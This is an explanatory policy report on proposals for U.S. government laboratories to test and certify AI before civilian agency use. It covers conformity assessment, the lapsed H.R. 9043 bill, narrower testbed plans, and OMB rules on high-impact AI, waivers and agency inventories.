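# Government laboratories for testing and certifying AI before civilian use

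## What government testing and certification of AI means

Government testing of AI is the measurement, by a public body, of what an AI system does on set tasks. Government certification goes further: an authorised body states formally that the system meets a written requirement, and the law may forbid its sale or use without that statement. The United States has long experience of testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department with no regulatory powers, started on automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*. (SI is short for "super intelligence", which NIST's web pages now use as a name for AI in general.)

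Civilian agencies, such as those that pay benefits, are the federal agencies outside the military and the intelligence services. A 2024 bill in Congress raised the question of whether they should have their own laboratories to test AI systems and certify them before officials use them on the public. Testing at that stage is called "pre-deployment" testing because it comes before the system handles real cases or reaches users. Most of the terms for such a scheme come from product safety, where they have stricter meanings than in everyday speech.

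### Standards, tests, certificates and accreditation

"Conformity assessment" is the general term for showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, breaks it into steps, starting with a standard. A standard is a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules or characteristics for repeated use. A performance standard for a water pipe gives the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer, whereas a design standard specifies the material, such as copper of a given gauge. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for new designs.

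A laboratory then tests the product by measuring certain characteristics under a set procedure and reporting the data. Somebody must still compare the data with the standard, decide whether the product conforms, and issue a statement if it does. A statement from the manufacturer is called a supplier's declaration of conformity, and only a statement from an independent body counts as certification. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its job. Surveillance means repeating some of the checks later so that the statement of conformity stays valid.

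A test of an AI system is usually called an "evaluation", meaning a structured measurement of what the system does on set tasks under stated conditions. The pass mark is the score or error rate at which somebody accepts or refuses the system, and many evaluations have none. NIST's AITE programme, which began in 2026, evaluates volunteers' models without certifying them. It runs the models on sequestered data (test data that developers never see, so they cannot have trained a model on it) and publishes the scores, but NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* states that NIST "does not approve, recommend, or endorse" any product based on those scores.

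Bicycle helmet testing illustrates all the parts. The standard is a federal regulation under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), and CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets* summarises the tests. The tester takes at least eight helmets of each size, chills two, heats two, soaks two and leaves two at room temperature, then straps each to a dummy head and drops it onto anvils that imitate pavement and kerbs. The helmet must hit the flat anvil at about 6.2 metres a second, which takes a fall of about two metres. The helmet fails if the acceleration in any sample, under any of the conditions, exceeds 300 times that of gravity (300 g). Separate pass marks cover how far the straps stretch (30 millimetres at most) and how much the rider can see to each side.

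For an adult's bicycle helmet, the manufacturer or importer issues the certificate, relying on what the CPSC calls a "reasonable testing program". The CPSC calls this certification, but in Carnahan and Phelps's terms it is a supplier's declaration, because no outside body vouches for the helmet. The rule for children's helmets is stricter. CPSC's *Rules Requiring Third Party Testing* lists bicycle helmets, so an outside laboratory that the CPSC has accepted for that particular rule must test the ones made for children. More than 600 laboratories worldwide have been accepted for at least one rule, according to CPSC's *Third Party Testing*. The firm, not the laboratory, still issues the certificate, and it must retest after any material change to the product. That duty would be much heavier for an AI developer that changes a model every few weeks.

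The value of accreditation depends on how well laboratories are checked. In January 2026, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2026) withdrew accreditation from four laboratories in China. Investigators had found falsified test reports at one. Two had concealed that other authorities had suspended or revoked their accreditation, and the fourth had passed furniture that later failed independent tip-over tests.

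### First, second and third parties

Testing by the maker is first-party testing, testing by the buyer or user is second-party, and testing by an independent outsider is third-party. NIST uses these terms for every kind of conformity assessment. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards, strictly defines a third-party laboratory as one with no interest in the supplier and no user's interest in the product. ANSI recommends such a laboratory where the risks of non-compliance are high. It says second-party testing suits a buyer who needs facts before judging whether a product complies.

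By that definition, an agency that tests software it intends to use is a second party, even if its staff are scrupulous. A laboratory in another department is closer to a third party, but may not fully be one if the government as a whole wants the system to be used.

A testing laboratory can count as a third party even if a manufacturer owns it. In 2010 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission recognised four "firewalled" laboratories as third parties, including two that belonged to companies of the toymaker Mattel. A laboratory that a manufacturer owns or controls needs accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories.

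### Three decisions a laboratory could serve

A government laboratory could supply evidence for three different decisions: whether an agency may use a system, whether a company may sell a product to the public, and whether a developer may release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). A laboratory built for one of these decisions might not be much use for the others.

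An agency that wants a chatbot to answer questions about disability benefits is a customer, so it can reject the product under its existing authority over its own purchases. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that procurement, like regulation, is one of the ordinary uses of conformity assessment in government. The tests have to resemble the agency's work, covering its rules and the questions claimants actually ask, in the languages they use. The agency would learn very little from a high score on a general science exam. If the agency rejects the chatbot, the vendor can still sell it to everyone else.

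Keeping a product off the market requires a statute. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, a firm must certify that its bicycle helmets comply with the safety standard before it can sell them. The regulator also needs a standard that firms can read in advance and a clear definition of the product. The helmet rule covers headgear marketed for cycling and excludes helmets marketed exclusively for skateboarding or baseball. A chatbot sold as an assistant for everything is much harder to define, and a standard that misses an essential characteristic gives false assurance of safety. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose safety standard covers the cord but not the heating element. Under trade law, a federal scheme must also admit foreign suppliers on the same terms as American ones and must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade.

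Releasing a frontier model raises a different worry, which is the worst that somebody could do with it. A high score on breaking into computers or planning work with pathogens is a reason for caution, and testing with too little effort is dangerous because it makes the model look weaker than it is. Evaluators therefore use "capability elicitation", adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can.

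NIST's centre for this work, CAISSI, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include no power to approve or refuse a release, and granting that power would require legislation. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft in September 2026 that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

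The states have mostly taken another approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the means to verify their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Massachusetts may go further. In July 2026 the state's senators approved a measure under which developers of the most powerful models would need outside experts to check them for catastrophic dangers. The House version does not include it, and the two chambers have until January 5, 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). A testing requirement would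 not by itself give the government the power to refuse approval to a model; the law would also have to specify the consequences of a bad result.

### The main kinds of AI test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It is cheap to repeat, and a computer can do the marking, often with another language model as the grader. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks to organisations short of time or expertise and concedes that they cannot meet every objective. Scores mislead if the model saw the questions in training, and they stop separating the best models once all of these score near the top. There is also a subtler problem, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) raises: evaluators who automate the marking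 tend to drift towards whatever a machine can mark. (The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.)

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. In the pilot of ARIA, a NIST programme for testing AI applications, testers tried to get a television chatbot to reveal the endings of series. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, to avoid using such information in an experiment. The NIST (2025) report on the pilot also counted it as a failure when an application withheld information it was free to give, so a chatbot could not get a perfect score by refusing every question.

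An uplift study measures how much a model helps a person do a task, normally by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not show.

The presumption can be wrong. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That summer Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models. The core sequence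 of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without, which is not a significant difference. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a real benefit. A later pooled analysis estimated that access to models likely multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also now well over a year old.

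*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on screen with written, multiple-choice and coding problems in biology. Those with a model were roughly four times as accurate as those without. A laboratory that ran only this study would have been far more alarmed than one that ran only the bench trial.

In a field trial, ordinary people use the system for realistic purposes and evaluators record what happens. In NIST's ARIA pilot, for instance, field testers planned a meal around their own dietary needs and then said how likely they were to cook it. The pilot also tested the same applications with fixed prompts and red teaming, which gives a rare chance to compare the three methods. One meal planner had a risk score of 6.30 out of 10 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 under red teaming and 2.80 in the field. One of the television chatbots showed the opposite pattern,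 scoring 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29. These are example results from a small pilot, and how reliable they are is a statistical question, but an official who saw scores from only one method could have badly misjudged the risk of either application.

### Five questions for every case

Testing schemes that sound similar can differ greatly in what they allow people to do. Five questions reveal these differences, and the helmet example shows how to answer each one.

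1. What does the laboratory test? For helmets it is the finished article in the condition in which the shop sells it, with and without its attachments. With AI it may be the bare model or the whole product, including the filters around it. Hong and colleagues, for example, used models with the safety classifiers switched off.
2. Who sets the pass mark? The CPSC wrote 300 g into a regulation. In NIST's AITE programme nobody sets one, and readers draw their own conclusions from the scores.
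3. Who can refuse? No official approves an adult's helmet before it goes on sale, but selling one that fails breaks the law. CAISSI can evaluate a frontier model and has no comparable law behind it.
4. Who pays? Helmet firms bear the cost of testing their own products. Where a firm also chooses the laboratory, the laboratory has a commercial reason to keep its client happy, and accreditation has to work against that.
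5. Who sees the result? A helmet firm must keep its test records for at least three years and produce them within 48 hours if CPSC staff ask. The cyclist gets a label. NIST posts AITE scores for anyone to read, so an agency choosing between two models could look at how each of them did.

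## The proposal for civilian agency laboratories and the arguments over it

On July 15, 2024, Representative Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill to create civilian agency laboratories under the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that deals with disasters. The bill never got past its first step in Congress, but others have proposed narrower versions, and most of the arguments for and against the idea come from those proposals.

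### What H.R. 9043 would have done

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9043* (2024), FEMA would assess the government's existing skills and recommend how to design and equip the laboratories. It would also develop centres to "score" AI systems that civilian agencies might acquire. The scoring would cover many objectives, including privacy, the right to opt out of AI, the rights of children and disabled people, and protection against automated decisions that threaten due process. Most of these are legal or political values with no agreed unit of measurement, so someone would have to decide what counts as a good answer before a centre could score a chatbot on "self-determination".

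FEMA would set up a digital repository of real cases stripped of personal information, then work out how to convert them into tests suited to each agency. For example, staff at an agency that wanted an AI assistant for disability claims could remove the names from old claims, give the system the facts and check whether its answers matched the agency's rules. The bill specifically included situations in which AI replaces workers who make decisions.

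The bill's design is flawed because it did not provide for sequestered data, and agencies could use the repository for training as well as testing.

FEMA would also have to ensure "the prohibition of automatic decision making" on any denial of benefits or services, though a system could still recommend a denial to an official or approve a claim by itself. The ban's reach is unclear because it appears in a list of requirements for using the real cases, and the bill gave FEMA no means of enforcing it against another department.

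A new Office of Artificial Intelligence Incident Reporting in Homeland Security would let agencies share their experience. The head of each civilian agency would have to report adverse experiences with AI already in use and what the agency did about them. This reporting could have been useful even without laboratories, since some failures only show up after deployment.

The word "certification" appears only in the bill's title and section heading. The text contains no pass mark, no certificate and no power to refuse a system, so an agency could have bought the one with the lowest score. Congress would have received regular progress reports, but the bill did not require anyone to publish the scores. Jackson Lee's one-sentence statement of purpose, reproduced by GovInfo, the government's publishing service, mentions capacity "to test and train" AI but not certification. In product-safety terms,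 the bill proposed second-party testing without a decision about conformity.

The bill authorised $20 billion, to remain available until spent, but Congress must still appropriate the money before any of it can be used. The sum is hard to explain. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) estimated that a NIST employee would cost an average of $270,000 in 2025. At that rate, $20 billion would pay about 7,400 people for ten years. The bill did not break the figure down into staff, buildings and computing.

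The House referred the bill to two committees on the day Jackson Lee introduced it. One of them, the Homeland Security Committee, sent it to two of its subcommittees, and GovInfo records no action after that. No hearing is on record, so nobody had to explain why a disaster agency should host the laboratories or what the $20 billion was for. POPVOX's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 9043*, shows no co-sponsors. Jackson Lee died four days after introducing the bill, as Vertuno reported in *Longtime Texas Rep. Sheila Jackson Lee, who had pancreatic cancer, dies* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and *Federal Civilian Agency AI Testing and Certification Act*, its entry in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, marks it as defunct.

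### Three narrower plans

Huang's *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (2022) proposed a federal testbed, a facility equipped for rigorous, repeatable tests. The memo was written for two policy organisations, the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* would set up a pilot programme of testbeds. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, proposes a research laboratory for the Commerce Department.

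| Plan | Host | Task | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9043 | FEMA | Score AI that civilian agencies may acquire | $20 billion authorised | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Huang's testbed | NIST | Write a "report card" on AI that agencies buy to serve the public | No figure given | Not adopted in this form |
| TEST AI Act of 2025 | NIST, with the Energy Department | Find out whether testbeds can produce measurement standards for AI that agencies use | No sum authorised | In committee in mid-2026; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
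| National AI Laboratory | An outside contractor, for the Commerce Department | Study and evaluate advanced models; support standards and export controls | A few tens of millions of dollars a year for a small version | Still a proposal |

Huang's plan comes closest to meeting the everyday needs of a benefits agency. The agency would send NIST each model with information on its purpose, who designed it, where the training data came from and which groups of people it affects. A team of computer scientists, lawyers, economists, ethicists and others would then decide, case by case, how to test it. A report card would explain the method, give the results, list ways the system could fail and recommend how to monitor it in use. The plan sets no pass mark, and the agency would still decide for itself whether to use the model.

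Huang wrote before ChatGPT existed. Agencies today often rent access to a general-purpose model from a company that keeps its training data secret, so they could not fill in much of the packet. The team would have to rely more on watching how the product behaves.

NIST started a testbed programme, AITE, in July 2026. Its first areas are quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). The programme would be of little help to an agency choosing a chatbot for disability claims.

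Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the first version of the TEST AI Act in October 2023, and the Senate Commerce Committee reported a rewritten one in December 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2024) was largely about security. It covered red teaming and "blue-teaming", in which reviewers look for weaknesses in a system's defences and propose fixes. It focused primarily on AI that federal agencies already used or were considering. That version lapsed, and Luján introduced another in May 2025 with two Republicans and two other Democrats.

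The 2025 version starts from the more basic problem that nobody yet knows how to measure many of the qualities a buyer cares about. NIST and the Energy Department would have 180 days to agree on sharing staff and facilities. The Commerce Secretary would then have 90 days to form a working group of at most ten people from government, industry and universities, which would have a year to write a strategy. The strategy must identify the standards needed for reliability, privacy, data bias, security and several other qualities. NIST must develop the testbeds within two years of enactment, so if everyone took all the time allowed, it would have about three months to build them after receiving the strategy. The bill does not call for pass marks, which could only be set later.

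The TEST AI Act of 2025 was at its first stage in mid-2026, according to the bill-tracking pages of PolicySoup and PolicyRisk.

The National AI Laboratory would be a "federally funded research and development center", which the government pays for and a separate organisation runs under a long-term agreement, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The staff of such a laboratory are not civil servants, so it can pay them more than a government department could. The National AI Laboratory would evaluate models as companies release them, look for security flaws in foreign and American models, and advise on export controls. Civilian agencies would benefit mostly indirectly, through purchasing guidelines based on its evaluations.

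The Federation proposes either a small laboratory, with dozens of researchers and support staff, or a full one. As a guide to the size of the full laboratory, it cites the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Testing models that companies have already trained is far cheaper than training new ones, although the computing alone would still cost millions of dollars a year.

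None of these plans would let a laboratory stop an agency from using a system. Members of Congress have proposed much stronger rules for the commercial market. S. 2938, a Senate bill, would forbid developers to deploy advanced AI unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to the summary on Congress Docket.

### Arguments for agency laboratories

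The best argument for a laboratory close to the agencies is that AI can work well in one place and badly in another. Huang cites software for detecting collapsed lungs that was highly accurate at one clinical site but less accurate at another with different patients. A vendor's general benchmark score may be just as poor a guide to how its system will handle veterans' claims or student loans. Jackson Lee's repository of real cases was an attempt to solve this problem.

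But old cases contain mistakes. Another of Huang's examples is the hiring algorithm that Amazon tested and that the press exposed in 2018. It had learned from a decade of the company's hiring data and marked down applications containing the word "women". A laboratory that scored systems by their agreement with past decisions would reward the same fault. Experienced caseworkers who know the rules have to check the right answer to each case first, which is slow work.

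A test on real cases does not necessarily need a central laboratory, because the agency already holds the files. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have NIST's AI centre produce resources for agencies to run their own evaluations. That might be enough for a large department with its own data scientists, but a small agency with none would probably need someone else to do the testing.

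The second advantage is independence from vendors. A company testing its own chatbot can choose the tests on which it does well, and the agency may never hear about the others. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that AI companies study some of the same questions, but it wants the government to have its own experts who can act in the public interest. Federal rules would require the organisation running the federation's proposed laboratory to be free of conflicts of interest.

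An agency's own laboratory would still be a second party, and an agency that has announced an AI service wants a good result. Huang's plan has a similar problem because it would draw experts from the AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. That centre's job was to speed up the adoption of AI. Moving the tests to NIST would achieve less if the testers came from an office that promotes AI.

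Senator Luján and his co-sponsors put more emphasis on expertise inside government. The Office of Senator Luján (2023) described "a critical need for resources and government capacity" to test AI, and listed biased data, attacks on models and leaks of sensitive information among the dangers. The Office of Senator Durbin (2025) added that testing would build Americans' trust in AI.

The government would still need this expertise if it contracted the work out. Before the Commerce Department could set up the National AI Laboratory, it would have to show that the government had enough experts to judge the laboratory's work. The Federation suggests that NIST's centre for testing frontier models could provide them. Without such experts, an agency would have to trust a contractor's report, much as it now trusts the vendor's.

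One economic argument for a shared laboratory is that agencies would not have to repeat the same tests. If ten agencies are considering the same model, one laboratory could check once whether it leaks private data, and all ten could read the result. The Federation wants a standard federal science of measurement so that people can compare models, and the TEST AI Act has a similar aim. Huang, however, warns against a uniform test because AI systems differ so much in their uses and effects. A test tailored to disability claims would be less useful to the National Park Service when choosing a visitor guide.

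The two views can be reconciled if the laboratory shares its tests for security and privacy and each agency adds tests of its own rules. But a shared result applies only to the version tested, so if the vendor changes the model, the report becomes out of date for all ten agencies at once.

### Arguments against them

The easiest objection to H.R. 9043 is its cost. Its $20 billion would run the Software Engineering Institute for about 150 years. Later sponsors have asked for far less. Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would authorise $10 million for NIST's AI centre in fiscal year 2027. A small laboratory on the Federation's model would cost several times that, but still far less than $20 billion, so the H.R. 9043 figure is a poor guide to what the idea has to cost. There is no official estimate. The Congressional Budget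 Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) covered the 2024 version of the TEST AI Act but did not estimate the spending it would need from future appropriations.

Some of the concern about duplication comes from supporters of federal testing. Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper sponsor the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would create new testbeds but require the Commerce Secretary to avoid duplicating the work of the Energy Department's laboratories and industry. An earlier version cleared committee in 2024 but was not included in the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Agencies also do some testing themselves, and NIST has AITE and its centre for frontier models.

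Federal rules require proof that existing sources cannot do the job of a new laboratory. In support of its own proposed laboratory, the Federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute works for the military, that NIST's existing contractor-run centre concentrates on cybersecurity, and that laboratories such as Los Alamos mainly use AI for scientific discovery. This is a reasonable case for a new centre to study frontier models, but it supports H.R. 9043 much less, because the Federation's plan hardly mentions software for paying benefits either.

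Delay is a more serious problem in AI than in most fields. Recent research centres of the kind the Federation wants took about 18 months to establish, which it admits is a long time in AI. Huang's team would also design a separate evaluation for every model and set no time limit, so an agency might wait months for a report on a version the vendor had already replaced. Huang's defence is that "perfect cannot be the enemy of the good", and a laboratory could start with the few systems that affect people most. A laboratory with no power to refuse need not delay anything, since the agency can go ahead without the score, but a busy agency can then ignore the laboratory.

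Some critics of AI legislation fear it will harm American technology as a whole. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls a draft bill by Senator Blackburn a threat to American leadership, objecting to its rules on copyright and a study of nationalisation, among other things. That objection has little force against laboratories that test only what the government buys and leave the rest of the market alone.

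Even a well-funded laboratory could fail for lack of staff. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhD graduates often join AI companies for twice the pay cap that applies to the great majority of government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Some also hold shares in AI companies, which complicates employing them in government. The Federation proposes hiring outside the civil service and offering researchers the freedom to publish. That may well attract people who want to study how frontier models work, but it is less clear that they would want to spend their days checking a chatbot's answers about housing benefits. Experienced caseworkers may matter more than famous researchers for that job.

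False assurance is the danger that officials will trust a result more than the test deserves. Huang, who supports a testbed, concedes that in 2022 there were no standard metrics for an AI system's robustness or security. Under the TEST AI Act of 2025, work would still begin with the question of whether such standards are feasible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and the same caution applies to a federal certificate. Huang's report card is a partial remedy because it describes the system's limits and the reasons for each test. A single score of the kind H.R. 9043 proposed would omit these details, and a hurried official would probably read a high score as approval.

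Political control of AI testing came into dispute in 2026, when Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies over the secrecy of the Trump administration's voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The nonprofit alleged that the framework could conceal corruption and manipulation of AI, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The refusal does not prove the allegation, but it shows how hard it can be for outsiders to find out what a government test involves.

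Agency laboratories could have the same trouble, and H.R. 9043 had few safeguards against it. The Homeland Security Secretary and the FEMA Administrator, both political appointees, would have decided how to score systems on contested matters such as "gender identification" and "democratic norms". A new administration could have reversed the scoring without changing the law. The bill did not require the scores to be published, so the public might not have noticed.

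Other plans include some safeguards. The TEST AI Act would have government officials, industry and universities review the test results together. Lieu's bill would let staff and members of the public report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously. A contractor-run laboratory has its own management, but the department that pays for it approves its work and must renew the agreement at least every five years. Publishing the results would be a more direct safeguard, but vendors are likely to resist it. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would exempt from freedom-of-information requests any material that a company taking part in the tests considers confidential.

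## How civilian agencies test the AI they use today

Civilian agencies must already test some AI before using it on the public. Each agency does its own testing under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The main rules are in OMB's 2025 memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. A companion memo of the same date, M-25-22, covers buying AI. M-25-21 gives much the same guidance as the Biden-era memo it replaced, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

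In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* added rules for buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. That memo left the other two in place, and agencies were still applying M-25-21 in autumn 2026.

### From classification to waiver

An agency starts by deciding whether a use of AI is "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The label applies to the use, not the product, so the same chatbot could be high-impact when it screens benefit claims but not when it drafts meeting minutes. OMB lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including ruling on applications for benefits, detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects.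 An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule them. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision.

Under M-25-22, agencies must make an initial judgement, before signing a contract, of whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses, MeriTalk reported. Agencies had 270 days to revisit their buying procedures, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*.

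An agency must test an AI system before deploying it for a high-impact use, and the test must reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. Often the agency cannot see the code or training data because they belong to a vendor. OMB then allows it to question the system and observe its answers, or to give the vendor test data and get the results back. A vendor that runs the test sees the questions, so the data is no longer sequestered. OMB recommends, but does not require, that agencies make sure vendors do not train their systems on the test data. OMB's memo sets no standard test, minimum number of cases or pass mark, so each agency decides how many wrong answers about, for example, disability benefits are acceptable.

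The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The official must receive the reviewer's comments but may go ahead despite them.

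Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for harmful effects and for changes in the system or in how staff use it. The agency must reassess the system after any change big enough to make the earlier tests misleading. It must also train the staff who operate the system, keep a human accountable, take feedback from users and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the AI. OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to comply.

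One of the two exemptions from the requirements is for pilots that are limited in scale and duration and that the chief AI officer has certified. In a pilot, the agency has to apply the safeguards only "where practicable" and let people opt out only "when possible", so some claimants could deal with a system that nobody has fully tested.

The other way is a waiver, which only the chief AI officer can grant. The officer must find in writing that meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver first. The officer's job also includes promoting AI, and a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

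The Department of Homeland Security has gone further by letting its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, under a directive that took effect in September 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should continue to apply to high-impact uses. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that this requirement will restrain an officer who wants to grant a waiver.

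### Uses that escape testing

An agency can avoid both the tests and the waiver if it decides that the AI is not a "principal basis" for its decisions. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. The office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies a separate justification for the decision (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). The office's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

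Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but not this conclusion. Under it, an agency need not test an AI tool that summarises applications and recommends candidates, even though the tool can have a large effect on who gets the job.

M-25-21 gives some support to both sides. A use can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision, but AI can also play a part in a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it. But the personnel office's reading depends on how carefully officials review the AI's work. A manager with 300 applications may read only the summaries, and without a test the agency does not know how often those are wrong.

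Agencies have used this reasoning widely. The 2025 inventory contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the Brookings Institution, a think tank, matched uses by name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the matched uses that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

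Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would close the loophole, but it would also cover many minor uses, so agencies would have to test far more systems with the same staff.

### What the inventories show

Civilian agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. For 2025, 41 agencies reported 3,611 uses and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 215 of these, the Justice Department 114, Homeland Security 55 and the Social Security Administration 9. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses, 447, but classed only two as high-impact. The VA's list includes tools that summarise clinical data and a voice robot for its call centres, according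 to GovExec (2026).

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent website from AI Analytics, tallies what agencies reported about safeguards for the 445 high-impact uses in OMB's published file.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
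| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies reported completed testing for only about one high-impact use in ten. The true share may be higher, because agencies that left the entry blank may still have done testing, and some of the systems were still in development. Brookings looked only at deployed systems and found that more than 85% of the high-impact ones lacked at least some of the required information about safeguards. All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody has checked the tests behind the 45 positive answers.

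Some of the gaps may be failures of reporting. Friedler noticed that the VA, which has almost half of all the high-impact uses, had published more about its risk management in 2024 than in 2025. But several parts of the Justice Department had not finished their assessments as the April 2026 deadline approached, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. FedScoop reported that several agencies revised their inventories around the deadline. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label, which also removes the duty to test.

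There appears to be no government-wide total for waivers. Agencies announce their waivers separately, and an agency with none must say so, as the VA's inspector general does on its *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* web page. Test results are harder to find, because the memo does not require agencies to publish them. The Labor Department keeps its impact assessment forms in a "secure repository", according to FedScoop.

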